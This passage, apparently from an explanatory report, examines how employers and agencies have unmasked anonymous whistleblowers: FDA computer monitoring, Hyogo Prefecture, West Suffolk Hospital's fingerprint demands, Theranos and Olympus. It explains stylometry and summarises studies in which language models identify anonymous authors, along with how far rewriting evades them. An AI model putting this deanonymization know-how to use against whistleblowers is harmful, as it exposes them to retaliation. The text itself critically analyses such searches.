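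The FDA said it acted to protect companies' confidential information, and federal law does forbid its staff to release trade secrets. The FDA (2014) later told Congress about Liang, an employee who used unpublished information about drugs to trade in the companies' shares and received a 60-month prison sentence. The case shows why drug and device companies need the FDA to keep secrets, although Liang wanted money and the device scientists were warning about radiation.

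Suspicion fell on Robert Smith, a medical officer, partly because the New York Times article had quoted him. But his comments came from internal FDA communications, so anyone with access to the same papers could have supplied them. The FDA had better evidence against him concerning a different leak. After a Wall Street Journal reporter quoted an internal memo in October 2009, the agency checked who had opened the files. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), Smith was the only person who had opened them without a valid reason. (The report calls him "Scientist 1", but congressional investigators named him in their own report the same month.)

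### Who approved the monitoring

The General Electric letter reached Ruth McKee, the executive officer of the FDA's device center, on 21 April 2010. A contractor installed monitoring software on Smith's work laptop the next day.

The officials later disagreed about who had made the decision. The House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a staff report for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, quotes their testimony. Jeffrey Shuren, the center's director, had asked McKee to find ways to identify the source, but said Lori Davis, the FDA's chief information officer, had authorized the monitoring. Davis said McKee had asked whether her staff could do it, and she had treated his request as the authorization. Joe Albaugh, the head of information security, described himself as only "a pass through".

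The inspector general concluded that Shuren knew about the monitoring and approved it, but nobody put the authorization in writing. The inspector general also found no sign that anyone had consulted a lawyer beforehand or considered another way to investigate.

### What the software recorded

The FDA used two programs. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied the contents of the computer and sometimes of personal memory drives plugged into it. It could also recover deleted files.

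Taking one picture every five seconds, Spector would produce 5,760 pictures in an eight-hour day and 57,600 in ten working days. The contractor's staff reviewed tens of thousands of them by hand. AI tools that search staff messages can now do much of this work.

McKee gave the contractor a sheet of search terms, including "colonography", the use of CT scans to examine the colon, and the letter K followed by digits, the format of the FDA's application numbers. The sheet also listed six colleagues for whom Smith might have been ghostwriting official reports, so the search had a second purpose from the start, unrelated to the press.

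The search terms limited which screenshots the staff passed on, but not what Spector recorded. The screenshots captured what the scientists were writing, so the FDA obtained their messages to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and their own lawyers, as well as draft whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins.

An inquiry into one leak produced an interim report, dated 3 June 2010, that showed whom the agency's critics talked to. The report was based on two weeks of screenshots and sorted people into "primary", "secondary", "ancillary" and "media outlet" subjects. The ancillary subjects were outside the agency and included a member of Congress and congressional staff.

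The FDA extended the monitoring to four more scientists, partly because of what it had found on Smith's computer. It had ended all the monitoring by October 2011.

| Scientist | Monitoring began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22 April 2010 | On leave from 7 July 2010; appointment expired on 31 July |
| Scientist 2 | 24 May 2010 | Off duty with pay from May 2011; terminated in October 2011 |
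| Scientist 3 | 30 June 2010 | Appointment not renewed in November 2010 |
| Scientist 4 | 30 June 2010 | Notice of removal in December 2010; temporarily reappointed in February 2012 |
| Scientist 5 | 30 June 2010 | Still employed in February 2014 |

### Looking for a past leak by watching the present

The committee pointed out that the FDA was investigating a past leak but monitored what the scientists did afterward. FDA managers could not clearly tell the committee why. The contractor's team leader explained to the inspector general that people usually send such documents through personal web-based email, which leaves few traces on the computer, so the old messages were probably unrecoverable.

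If he was right, the FDA had a reason to watch for the next leak. But monitoring would not reveal who had sent documents to the New York Times before March unless the source later mentioned it. The committee found that the monitoring never identified who had leaked to either newspaper.

The monitoring did turn up other disclosures. Shuren wrote that Smith had sent confidential information about devices to a former FDA scientist. In the spring of 2011 the center apologized to several companies whose confidential information an employee had emailed out in July or August 2010, months after the article that started the search. A search that records everything is likely to find a broken rule, and the organization can then count the search as a success without having answered the original question.

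The FDA also pushed for a criminal case. The inspector general's office declined to investigate in May 2010 because it saw no evidence of a crime and thought whistleblower law might protect the disclosures. After the FDA asked again, the office opened an investigation, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Grassley called the agency's approach "a sort of management by investigation", according to The Washington Times (2014).

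### 80,000 pages on a public website

Smith and several colleagues sued in January 2012. That May, the FDA wanted PDF copies of the surveillance records, and its parent department had a contractor, Quality Associates, make them. The contractor put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where anyone could search them from 3 to 9 May.

The published pages included the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers. They also included companies' confidential information, the kind of information the FDA had begun the search to protect.

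The department called part of this a clerical error. On its order form, someone had ticked "no" for both personal and sensitive information. The department also said it had told Quality Associates that the files were sensitive. The committee doubted this, because the FDA had not marked the files as confidential and there was no written record of a warning. The form wasn't a useful safeguard, since staff submitted it only after the contractor had finished the work.

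### The inspector general and Congress disagree

The inspector general thought the FDA had good reason to worry about leaks. A notice at login told staff that they had no right to privacy on the system. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had read the keystroke logs, used a scientist's password or set out to capture messages to Congress, but faulted the FDA for not working out in advance, with its lawyers, whether such broad monitoring was consistent with the Constitution's limits on government searches and with whistleblower law. The inspector general didn't rule on whether the monitoring was legal, because the scientists' lawsuit was still pending.

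The committee's staff report went further and called the surveillance unlawful where it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. House Democrats defended the surveillance by citing the inspector general's findings, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

The dispute is partly about whether intent matters. In 2012 guidance, the Office of Special Counsel criticized monitoring "specifically designed" to target protected disclosures, and the FDA's monitoring apparently was not designed for that. But lack of intent is a weaker defense for what the agency did after 3 June 2010. By then it had a report that listed a member of Congress among Smith's contacts, and it went on to monitor three more scientists with the same software.

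The law on leaks to the press is also less clear than either side suggested. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, unless another law specifically forbids the disclosure, as one does for trade secrets. An email about a dangerous scanner may therefore be protected even if its attachment is not. Shuren himself told a colleague he understood staff could give the press confidential commercial information if they thought the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger to public health. On that view, the agency could not know that a leak was improper just by identifying the leaker.

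In September 2013 the FDA issued interim rules that require written approval from a senior official, legal advice and a narrow scope for any monitoring. The rules satisfied the inspector general, but the committee objected that approval alone doesn't keep protected messages out of the files, and it wanted the FDA to filter them out. The objection seems right, because a senior official also approved the monitoring in 2010, and written approval would not have changed what Spector recorded.

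### An official computer in Hyogo

An anonymous document dated 12 March 2024 accused Motohiko Saito, the governor of Hyogo Prefecture, of misconduct. The prefectural assembly reproduced the text in *文書問題調査特別委員会議事順序* (2024). The assembly's *文書問題調査特別委員会 調査報告書* (2025) examines each of the document's seven sets of allegations, which include accepting gifts, improper election campaigning, kickbacks from local banks in connection with a baseball victory parade, and "power harassment", the Japanese term for a superior's abuse of subordinates.

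The prefectural government searched for the document's author, and Saito took part although the document was about him. Officials identified the author as a senior official who had run the prefecture's regional office in Nishi-Harima. During the search in March, they found private information about the author on an official computer, according to The Japan Times.

The prefecture then disciplined the author. Jiji Press' *Hyogo Governor Apologizes over Harassment, Rejects Illegality Charge* calls the sanction a "punitive dismissal". The local newspaper Kobe Shimbun uses a Japanese term for disciplinary action that covers anything from a reprimand to dismissal, so "punitive dismissal" may be a mistranslation.

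The author died in July 2024. In September a panel of six lawyers, which the prefecture had set up, began to investigate.

### The panel's findings and Saito's reply

The panel reported on 19 March 2025. According to Jiji Press' *3rd-Party Panel Criticizes Hyogo Govt for Identifying Whistleblower*, it recognized the author as a whistleblower, found that the prefecture had broken the whistleblower protection law by identifying the author, and called Saito's part in this "extremely inappropriate". It also found the disciplinary action invalid. An assembly committee had already concluded that the prefecture's conduct was very probably illegal. Japan has since tightened that law.

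Jiji's reports conflict on how much harassment the panel found. That day, Jiji reported that the panel had confirmed harassment in six of the ten cases it investigated, but a week later it reported that the panel had identified ten cases. The later number is probably correct. If the panel upheld ten allegations and rejected six, a reporter could easily have mixed up the two numbers. Either way, the panel confirmed a substantial part of what the author had written about Saito's treatment of staff.

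Saito apologized to prefectural workers on 26 March 2025 for causing them "discomfort and burdens", but he denied that the search was illegal and doubted that the document counted as whistleblowing. Staley had relied on a similar argument at Barclays. In both cases the person accused had a strong interest in whether the complaint counted as whistleblowing, and the search was over before anyone independent had considered the matter.

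Shuya Nomura, a law professor and attorney, made a more careful argument that may help Saito. In a written opinion (*意見書*), Nomura urged the assembly to distinguish illegal conduct from conduct that was lawful but unwise, to avoid judging with hindsight, and to remember that the law leaves officials some choice of means. This is sensible advice, particularly when a governor's job may depend on the assembly's judgment. But the panel does seem to have distinguished illegal from unwise conduct, since it called the search illegal and Saito's personal involvement inappropriate.

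Voters had returned Saito to office in November 2024, four months before the panel reported. In an interview on 10 November 2026, he again said that the prefecture had acted properly up to and including its decision to discipline the author, according to Kobe Shimbun's *再選2年斎藤知事インタビュー* (2026).

### How the author's data spread

In April 2024 Chiaki Inomoto, head of the prefecture's general affairs department, showed three assembly members printouts of the author's private information and explained them. The information could affect what the members thought of the author, but it could not help them judge whether Saito had harassed his staff or accepted gifts.

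A separate panel investigated this leak and concluded in 2025 that Inomoto had very probably acted on the instructions of Saito and the vice governor, Yasutaka Katayama. Saito told the panel he thought he had heard about the information but had given no instructions about it, and believed that Inomoto had acted on his own. The prefecture suspended Inomoto for three months.

In June 2025 Hiroshi Kamiwaki, a professor at Kobe Gakuin University, filed a criminal complaint against all three, alleging that they had broken public servants' duty of confidentiality. On 27 March 2026 prosecutors decided not to indict any of them. Jiji Press' *Hyogo Governor Not Indicted over Info Leak Case* reports that prosecutors cited insufficient suspicion for Saito and Katayama, but "suspension of prosecution" for Inomoto. In Japan, suspension usually means that prosecutors think they could prove the offense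 but see no need for a trial.

The decision not to prosecute is consistent with the panel's conclusion, because prosecutors need enough evidence to convict someone, while the panel could say what it thought very likely. On 14 October 2026 a prosecution inquest committee, a group of citizens who review decisions not to prosecute, upheld the decision for all three men, as Kobe Shimbun's *斎藤元彦知事ら3人「不起訴相当」* (2026) reported. In June 2026 a committee of the assembly put off a bill to cut Saito's pay over the leak for the fourth time, according to Okanishi (2026), in *斎藤知事「最終的には議会の判断」*.

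To find out whether an official wrote the document, the prefecture could have had an outside examiner search the computer for it, report yes or no, and return everything else unread. The prefecture would then not have seen most of this information, and Inomoto would have had nothing to print. The examiner would still have exposed a whistleblower, however, which is what the panel found illegal. A US court took on a task similar to the examiner's with the devices that the FBI had seized from the reporter Hannah Natanson.

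## Handwriting, fingerprints and writing style as evidence

In Hyogo, officials searched a computer for traces of an anonymous document. The document itself can also help identify its author through handwriting, fingerprints or, even when typed, writing style. In 2019, West Suffolk Hospital in eastern England tried to use handwriting and fingerprints to identify who had written anonymously to the husband of a patient who had died.

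### A letter to a widower

Susan Warby died on 30 August 2018, five weeks after emergency bowel surgery at the hospital. Staff had connected her arterial line to a bag of dextrose, a sugar solution, instead of saline, and nobody noticed until the next day. In October her husband, Jon, received a typed letter, signed "Operating Theatre Staff", in a handwritten envelope. It said that the anesthetist who made the mistake had earlier injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and that the hospital had hushed this up.

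Part of this was true. Outram (2021) confirmed in *West Suffolk Review*, the report of an independent inquiry, that in November 2017 the anesthetist, whom she calls Dr A, had given himself a painkiller and magnesium for back pain while responsible for an anesthetized patient. Two executives let him keep working without restrictions, over the objections of senior colleagues. But he had not caused the error with Warby's fluid. The hospital was already investigating that error and fully disclosed it in a report sent to Warby's husband.

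Jon Warby gave the letter to the police, who found fingerprints on the envelope but decided not to open a criminal investigation. The NHS trust that runs the hospital learned of the letter on 20 December. Its executives thought they had handled both incidents properly, so they took the letter to be malicious. They also suspected a data breach because the writer knew the Warbys' address. They tried to find out who had sent the letter, but Outram found no evidence that they considered why it had been sent.

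They had some reason to be angry. Everyone Outram interviewed thought it wrong to send such a letter to a grieving man. But the hospital had investigated the self-medication as a confidential staff matter. Outram pointed out that the writer may not have known about that investigation or the one into the fluid error. The writer may therefore have honestly believed there was a cover-up.

### From 201 names to seven

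The trust began by checking its access records. Between Warby's admission and the end of October, staff had opened her electronic records more than 26,000 times, and 201 people had opened the section that showed her address. The investigators narrowed these 201 to 131 by a method that nobody could later explain to Outram. In January 2019 they asked all 131 why they had looked. Most had been treating her, and some could hardly believe they were being asked.

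The log could easily have missed the writer. Warby's address was also on paper notes and sticky labels around the intensive care unit, and anyone in the operating theaters could look it up on a computer with a shared login.

The trust then cut the 131 names to seven. It picked people who had no obvious reason to open the records, who knew about Dr A's self-medication, or whom another suspect had named. Knowledge of the incident was a weak test, because most people in anesthetics and the operating theaters had heard something about it. In practice, the trust picked out critics, as four of the seven had raised concerns about Dr A, three of them about the self-medication. They had complained openly, so managers knew who they were. A person who is willing to sign a complaint is not the obvious suspect for an anonymous letter, though they may turn to one if the complaint gets nowhere.

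### What a refusal shows

The trust's deputy chief operating officer, who had no forensic experience, interviewed six of the seven suspects in April and May 2019 and asked for their fingerprints and handwriting samples. The seventh, an anesthetist whom Outram calls Dr C, was on sick leave. One senior doctor gave fingerprints, which did not match those on the envelope, and the trust stopped suspecting that doctor. The other six refused.

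In August the trust asked them to explain themselves. It warned that giving no reason, or an inadequate one, "could be evidence which implicates you" in writing the letter. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, replied that the tone was intimidating and that the request went far beyond what an employer can reasonably expect.

The refusals were also nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that one of the seven wrote the letter and would certainly have refused. Five of the six innocent people refused too, so a refusal was only 1.2 times as likely from the author as from anyone else. Because the access records were weak, it was also quite possible that none of the seven wrote it, in which case all six refusals came from innocent people.

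Even a matching fingerprint would not have identified the sender by itself, because postal workers handle envelopes and the envelope may have come from a box in a shared office. The lack of a match proves even less, because people who work in operating theaters always have gloves nearby.

By early October the trust had given up on fingerprints after protests from its doctors, but the handwriting analysis went ahead. The Independent, which reported that the trust had backed down, put the cost of the checks at almost £2,500. That was a small sum for a hospital, but nobody seems to have counted the hours executives spent on the search.

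### Two experts, two answers

The handwriting analysis began before anyone had agreed to it. In January 2019 the trust's workforce director thought the writing on the anonymous envelope resembled that on an envelope in which she had received a petition started by Dr C. She sent both envelopes to a handwriting expert, although the petition envelope carried only two words, her name. The expert said so little writing severely restricted the comparison, but he found "moderate evidence" that one person had written both.

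The director then wanted to send him only Dr C's handwriting. A colleague warned that this would look like singling her out, and the trust waited until late August, when it sent samples from five suspects. Two of them had strong alibis, since one was overseas and the other confined to bed after surgery when the letter was posted in Peterborough. The trust had already told both that they were no longer involved.

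This time the expert concluded that Dr C had "more likely than not" written the envelope. On the scale he used, that is the fourth of five levels, below conclusive, very strong and strong evidence. The trust had not told the expert that 131 people had opened the records. It added the letter to a disciplinary case it was already pursuing against Dr C.

Dr C hired her own expert, who asked for a wider range of samples and concluded without qualification that she was not the author. The outside investigator in the disciplinary case was skeptical of this report because Dr C had supplied new samples and the test was not blind. Those criticisms are fair, but a test is also hardly blind when managers pick the five suspects sent to the expert. The investigator decided that the trust could reasonably believe she was the author, partly because of her "unwavering and undeterred pursuit" of the Dr A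 affair. This treated her earlier complaints, which had helped to make her a suspect, as evidence against her.

Outram did not try to establish who wrote the letter, but she did not believe it was Dr C. She noted that Dr C had complained openly and had not opened the records after Warby's death. When the letter was posted, Dr C was on sick leave and had little reason to write to the family, because two members of the trust's board were taking her concerns seriously. The trust dropped the disciplinary case about 20 months after starting it.

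### The review and the apology

The story reached the national press in December 2019. Doctors had taken it to a campaign group, the Doctors' Association UK, which described the affair in *a finger-printing ‘witch hunt’ at West Suffolk to identify a whistleblower* (2020). Most of the trust's non-executive directors learned about the fingerprint requests from the news. In January 2020 the health service's inspectors cut the hospital's rating from "Outstanding" to "Requires Improvement", partly because some staff were afraid to raise concerns.

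The government then asked for an independent inquiry, and NHS England's *West Suffolk Review published* (2021) announced its results on 9 December. Outram called the use of fingerprints and handwriting "extremely ill-judged" and the original search of the records "not fit for purpose". She found no other case of an NHS employer asking for fingerprints in a non-criminal investigation. She accepted that the trust had to look into a possible data breach, but thought hunting for the author was impractical and unwise.

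The executives had told her in 2020 that they still felt they had to try. The chief executive, Stephen Dunn, blamed the awfulness of the letter, the apparent data breach and the fingerprints the police had already found. He admitted that the trust "didn't give enough thought to the severity of what we were embarking on". According to Patient Safety Learning's *'Witch hunt' NHS Trust boss steps down*, he announced his departure a few months before the review was due.

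His interim successor, Craig Black, took full responsibility in West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's *Response to independent review findings* and said the trust was "truly sorry to the staff and families affected". BBC News' *West Suffolk Hospital* reported that the hospital had already apologized during the inquiry to the staff involved. Six of the seven suspects had told Outram in 2020 that they were still distressed or angry.

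### From a telltale word to stylometry

Most anonymous reports now arrive through a website or by email, so investigators have no envelope to examine, but they can still study the wording. In September 2018 the New York Times published an anonymous op-ed by an official in the Trump administration who claimed to be resisting the president from within. Amateur detectives noticed the word "lodestar", which Vice President Mike Pence had used in several speeches. Pence's office denied he was the author. Two years later Miles Taylor, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, said he had written it.

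An unusual word can point to the wrong author, because colleagues pick up such words from one another and a careful writer can borrow one to mislead. Stylometry, the practice of inferring who wrote a text from measurable writing habits, therefore relies heavily on features that people barely notice. Its basic form has four steps.

1. Collect writing that each candidate is known to have produced, preferably of the same kind as the anonymous text.
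2. Count common words such as "the" and "but", and short sequences of characters such as "n't", which picks up contractions. Convert the counts to rates.
3. Compare the anonymous text with each candidate's profile. Divide each difference by the amount that the feature normally varies between people, so that frequent words don't swamp the others, and take the average.
4. Report the candidate with the smallest average difference.

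The example below uses three invented candidates and only three features, with rates per 1,000 words. Real programs may use hundreds of features.

| | "the" | "but" | "n't" | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous text | 60 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Normal variation between people | 8 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Candidate A | 52 | 7 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Candidate B | 64 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Candidate C | 44 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

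For candidate A, the three differences are 8/8, 1/2 and 6/3, or 1, 0.5 and 2, which average 1.17. Candidate B is the closest.

This method works poorly on short texts. A writer who uses "the" 60 times per 1,000 words would use it about nine times in a 150-word complaint. Chance alone could easily make that six or twelve, which is a rate of 40 or 80 per 1,000. That swing is larger than any difference between the candidates in the table. Profiles can also mislead if the known writing consists of cheerful emails to colleagues and the unknown text is a formal complaint to a regulator.

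### Closed lists and open searches

The four steps always produce a name. If the true author is a fourth person whom nobody considered, candidate B is still the closest of the three, and the output does not show the error. Picking from a closed list is therefore safe only when the author is certainly on it, and West Suffolk was not certain that its seven candidates included the author.

In an open search, the author could be almost anyone, so the searcher first has to find plausible candidates and must be able to conclude that none of them wrote the text. Searchers usually set a threshold and name someone only if the match is close enough. A stricter threshold usually raises precision, the share of the names given that are correct, and lowers recall, the share of identifiable authors who are correctly named.

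Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested both kinds of search on news articles. Their program measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words used only once, then gave the measurements to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which judged whether two authors were the same person. They rated how well the program identified known targets on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With 500 known articles per target, the program scored 0.83 when it looked for one writer, 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten. Adding more known articles improved the results up to about 300 per target.

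The open search was much harder. Using a database of articles by many journalists, the program ranked the right author first in 8% of cases and in its top three in 16%. Without the database, it had to search the web for candidates and never succeeded.

### Language models that recognize authors

Zhang and Zhang used a model from April 2025. Newer models do far better and need less help, partly because they also use the text's subject matter.

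The content of even a very short text can help identify its author. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a model could pick a scientific paper's author from five researchers in the same field after seeing only the title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty human researchers, judging five papers each, were right only 11% of the time, perhaps because the decoys misled them, so comparing the model with them makes it look better than it is. The model found the task much easier when the decoys came from unrelated fields. An employer trying to find out who wrote a technical complaint would face the harder version if every suspect works on the same project.

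Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used much longer lists of candidates. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and asked language models to match the two. The models summarized each person's posts, searched for similar summaries, and then reasoned about the best matches. When 90% of the matches they made were correct, the models found the right profile for 68% of the forum accounts among 1,000 candidates and for 55% among 89,000.

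Those people had linked their own accounts in public, so they probably took less care than a whistleblower would. The models also had a history of posts to analyze. A second test by the same researchers is closer to the case of a single anonymous statement. They gave partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists about their research to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly identified nine, by the researchers' own judgment, got two wrong and named nobody for the rest.

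*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. Models were given a single text and asked who had written it, without a list of candidates or a web search. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, for 49%.

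The model's stated confidence also helps show which of its answers are likely to be right. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. An employer could ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the others.

But the models recognize people whose writing they have seen, and conference reviewers publish a lot. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote fewer than 2% of texts by people it labeled as completely unfamiliar. A nurse or an accountant who has never published anything is fairly safe from this kind of search, but less safe from an employer that gives a model years of their emails to compare with the anonymous text. None of these four studies tested that, so their figures don't show how often a search within a company would succeed.

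### What rewriting does

A whistleblower can disguise their writing style by rewriting a text or asking a language model to do so. Zhang and Zhang compared a simple paraphrase with a guided rewrite, in which the model first identified the features that revealed the author and then changed them.

| | Original | Simple paraphrase | Guided rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one known target | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
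| Author among top three in open search | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Simple paraphrasing barely helped against someone who already suspected the author, because it often kept the sentence structure. The guided rewrite brought the score close to what random guessing would produce.

That was against a program that relied on measurements of style. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting by AI protects authors only partly against the newest models, because clues in the content survive. If "the pump failed twice on my shift" is rewritten in someone else's style, the employer can still work out which shift the author worked. An employee who pastes a draft complaint into a chatbot at work may also create an access record that identifies them more surely than their style could.

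### Why the number of suspects matters

Suppose a style test flags the true author 90% of the time and an innocent person 2% of the time. The probability that a flagged employee is the author depends on how many people took the test, but a manager might wrongly assume it is 98%.

Suppose a test has a 90% chance of flagging the author of a document and a 2% chance of flagging anyone else. If there are 500 candidates, one of whom is the author, the test wrongly flags about ten people on average. The chance that a flagged person is the author is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.98), or about 8%. With six candidates, the test wrongly flags only 0.1 people on average, and the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

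| Candidates | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 48% |
| 500 | 10 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. A flag is 45 times as likely for the author as for someone else, so it provides about 5.5 bits of evidence. That is plenty for choosing among six people but far too little for 500. Style evidence is therefore most useful after print logs or other records have narrowed the list of candidates. At the start of a search, it can do little more than suggest whom to look at next.

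The calculation assumes that one of the six candidates wrote the text and that each was equally likely to have done so. If the chance that the author is among the six is only 50%, the 90% falls to about 80%.

The method used to narrow the list of suspects beforehand also has to be sound. Suppose that similarities like the ones the first West Suffolk expert saw occur by chance in one person in 20. Among the four other suspects whose writing he examined, he would expect 0.2 such matches, so Dr C would stand out. Among the other 130 people who had opened Warby's records, he would expect six or seven. Outram made the same objection without the numbers. The expert's finding looked persuasive because managers had shortened the list by picking people who complained.

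### Colleagues who write alike

A false-alarm rate measured on strangers probably understates the rate among colleagues, who read the same memos and copy one another's phrases. If the test flags 10% of the author's innocent teammates instead of 2%, a flagged person in a group of six has only a 64% chance of being the author.

The journalist Kelsey Piper came across this effect by accident. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. Because she has published a great deal, she also tried messages from friends who haven't. The model failed to identify a friend who had written in a private online channel, but it named two of that friend's close friends, who were also in the channel. It attributed another friend's writing to a different friend.

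This kind of mistake is dangerous for an employer because the wrong name will seem plausible. The person will be on the right team, know the right people and perhaps share the author's complaints. The model's explanation may also be convincing. Piper found that the explanations were often nonsense even when the name was right. One was that a film she had reviewed was a favorite among effective altruists, which she doubted. A manager who already suspects someone may mistake such an explanation for evidence.

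## When the report's contents or its recipient reveal the reporter

A report can reveal the reporter without logs, printer dots or style analysis if it describes something only a few people knew. Its recipient may also pass on the document or the reporter's name. Barclays directors, for example, circulated the letter about Jes Staley's recruit, and The Intercept gave the NSA a copy of Reality Winner's document.

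### Details that few people know

If an anonymous complaint quotes a remark from a meeting of eight people, and two of them left before the remark, anyone looking for the reporter has six candidates without checking any logs. Mistakes and omissions in the complaint can also narrow the search. If it describes a safety failure but not the repair made the next day, the writer was probably away that day or too junior to hear about the repair.

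This reasoning fails when the people in the room tell others what they heard. If each of the six told two different colleagues about the remark, 18 people could have written the complaint, and a searcher who considers only the original six would miss two-thirds of them. Few organizations have records of such casual conversations.

A reporter can leave out the revealing details, but an investigator often needs them. "Patients are at risk" could come from anyone and is almost impossible to check. "The analyzer failed its quality control on Tuesday and we sent out the results anyway" is easy to check, but it probably came from someone who worked with the analyzer that day.

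An earlier complaint can also identify a reporter. An employee who complains to a manager without result and then writes anonymously to a regulator will probably repeat points the manager has already seen under the employee's name.

### Theranos and the repeated complaint

Tyler Shultz worked for eight months at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose directors included his grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz. According to KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Was George Shultz's Grandson*, he found that results varied widely when staff retested the same blood. He said Theranos made its tests look more consistent by routinely dropping outlying values from its validation reports. If four tests of one sample gave 10, 11, 12 and 30, dropping the 30 would make an unreliable device look fairly reliable.

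On 11 April 2014 Shultz emailed the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. He accused Theranos of doctoring its research and ignoring quality-control failures, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Holmes forwarded the email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics. Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022) says Shultz quit the day after sending his email.

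That year he also wrote under an alias to New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing program, which checks whether laboratories get accurate results. He later became a key source for the Wall Street Journal's 2015 exposé of the company.

It isn't clear how Theranos came to suspect him, but the contents of his complaints are a likely explanation. According to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016), his New York complaint accused Theranos of doctoring research and ignoring failed quality-control checks, the same two charges he made to Holmes. If an official or a journalist asked the company about either charge, Holmes and Balwani would naturally have thought of the employee who had raised both and then quit.

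An employee's open complaints are weaker evidence that they are the anonymous source than they seem. Suppose 40 employees, including Shultz, knew about the failed checks, and he was 100 times as likely as any one of the others to tell an outsider. The chance that he was the source would be 100/139, or about 72%. Theranos was right about Shultz, but West Suffolk Hospital also suspected people who had complained openly, and the independent reviewer did not believe that its main suspect had written the letter.

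Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his nondisclosure agreement. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company also hired private investigators to follow him and sent lawyers who pressed him to identify other employees who had blown the whistle. A company that finds one source can use that person to look for others, even those who never wrote anything down.

Shultz's parents added to the pressure by telling him to sign whatever the company wanted and move on, he recalls in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He repeatedly urged his grandfather to lead the board in holding Holmes accountable, but his grandfather refused at the time, according to BTPM (2022). In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of fraud.

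Shultz used an alias with the New York officials, while the Wall Street Journal knew his name and had to keep it confidential. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either of them identified him to Theranos. Both had good reason to put his allegations to the company, since a regulator has to check a complaint and a newspaper should let its subject reply. But they could make the source harder to guess. For example, an inspector could ask for every quality-control record from the past year instead of asking about one failed check.

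### Olympus: an email from the compliance section

Masaharu Hamada, a salesman at the Japanese camera and medical equipment maker Olympus, gave his name when he reported, so he was relying on confidentiality. A supplier had complained to him that Olympus was luring away the supplier's best employees. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he told his boss first and then the company's compliance unit.

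The Japan Times' *Protection law fails whistleblowers* (2011) describes what happened to the report Hamada made in June 2007. He reported that his boss was trying to hire a worker from a business partner, and feared that the partner would stop trusting Olympus. The compliance section was supposed to keep such reports secret, but it emailed Hamada's name and report to his boss and the personnel section.

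About four months later, Olympus moved Hamada out of sales, where he had a good record. It transferred him three times in all, to jobs that included research and quality control. It also made him study manuals for new recruits, according to AFP's *Olympus loses case against pre-scandal whistleblower* (2012).

The compliance section could have had a legitimate reason to contact both Hamada's boss and the personnel section. An accused manager should be able to answer the charge, and a personnel section that knows about a report can block a transfer that looks like revenge. But the boss could have explained his dealings with the supplier's staff without knowing Hamada's name.

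Hamada's boss might have guessed who made the report anyway, because Hamada had already raised the matter with him. But the email confirmed that Hamada had gone over his head. It may also have helped Hamada in court, since Olympus could hardly say that his managers didn't know he had reported.

Hamada sued in 2008. Olympus said it had transferred him, not demoted him, according to Fox News' *Whistleblower wins in Supreme Court in Japan first*. He lost in the district court, but on 31 August 2011 the Tokyo High Court ordered Olympus to pay him ¥2.2 million, then about $28,000, for the transfer. The Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal on 28 June 2012.

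Hamada won his case but did not get his old job back. More than a year after the Supreme Court ruling, Olympus had moved him to quality training, where he had no experience, according to KSL's *Whistleblower*. He was by then pursuing a second lawsuit over his treatment. Olympus settled that suit more than eight years after the compliance section sent his name to his boss. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the settlement was for ¥11 million, five times the original award, and that Olympus admitted it should have treated him better.

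### Pipeline: a notebook shown to a supervisor

A recipient can also expose a reporter by showing someone a document. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, investigated Pipeline Trading Systems, a private market where large investors traded big blocks of shares. Pipeline had not told its customers that an affiliated firm, Milstream Strategy Group, was on the other side of most of their trades. In 2011 Pipeline settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and two of its executives paid $100,000 each, according to The TRADE's *SEC fines Pipeline for “misleading” institutions over use of prop desk*.

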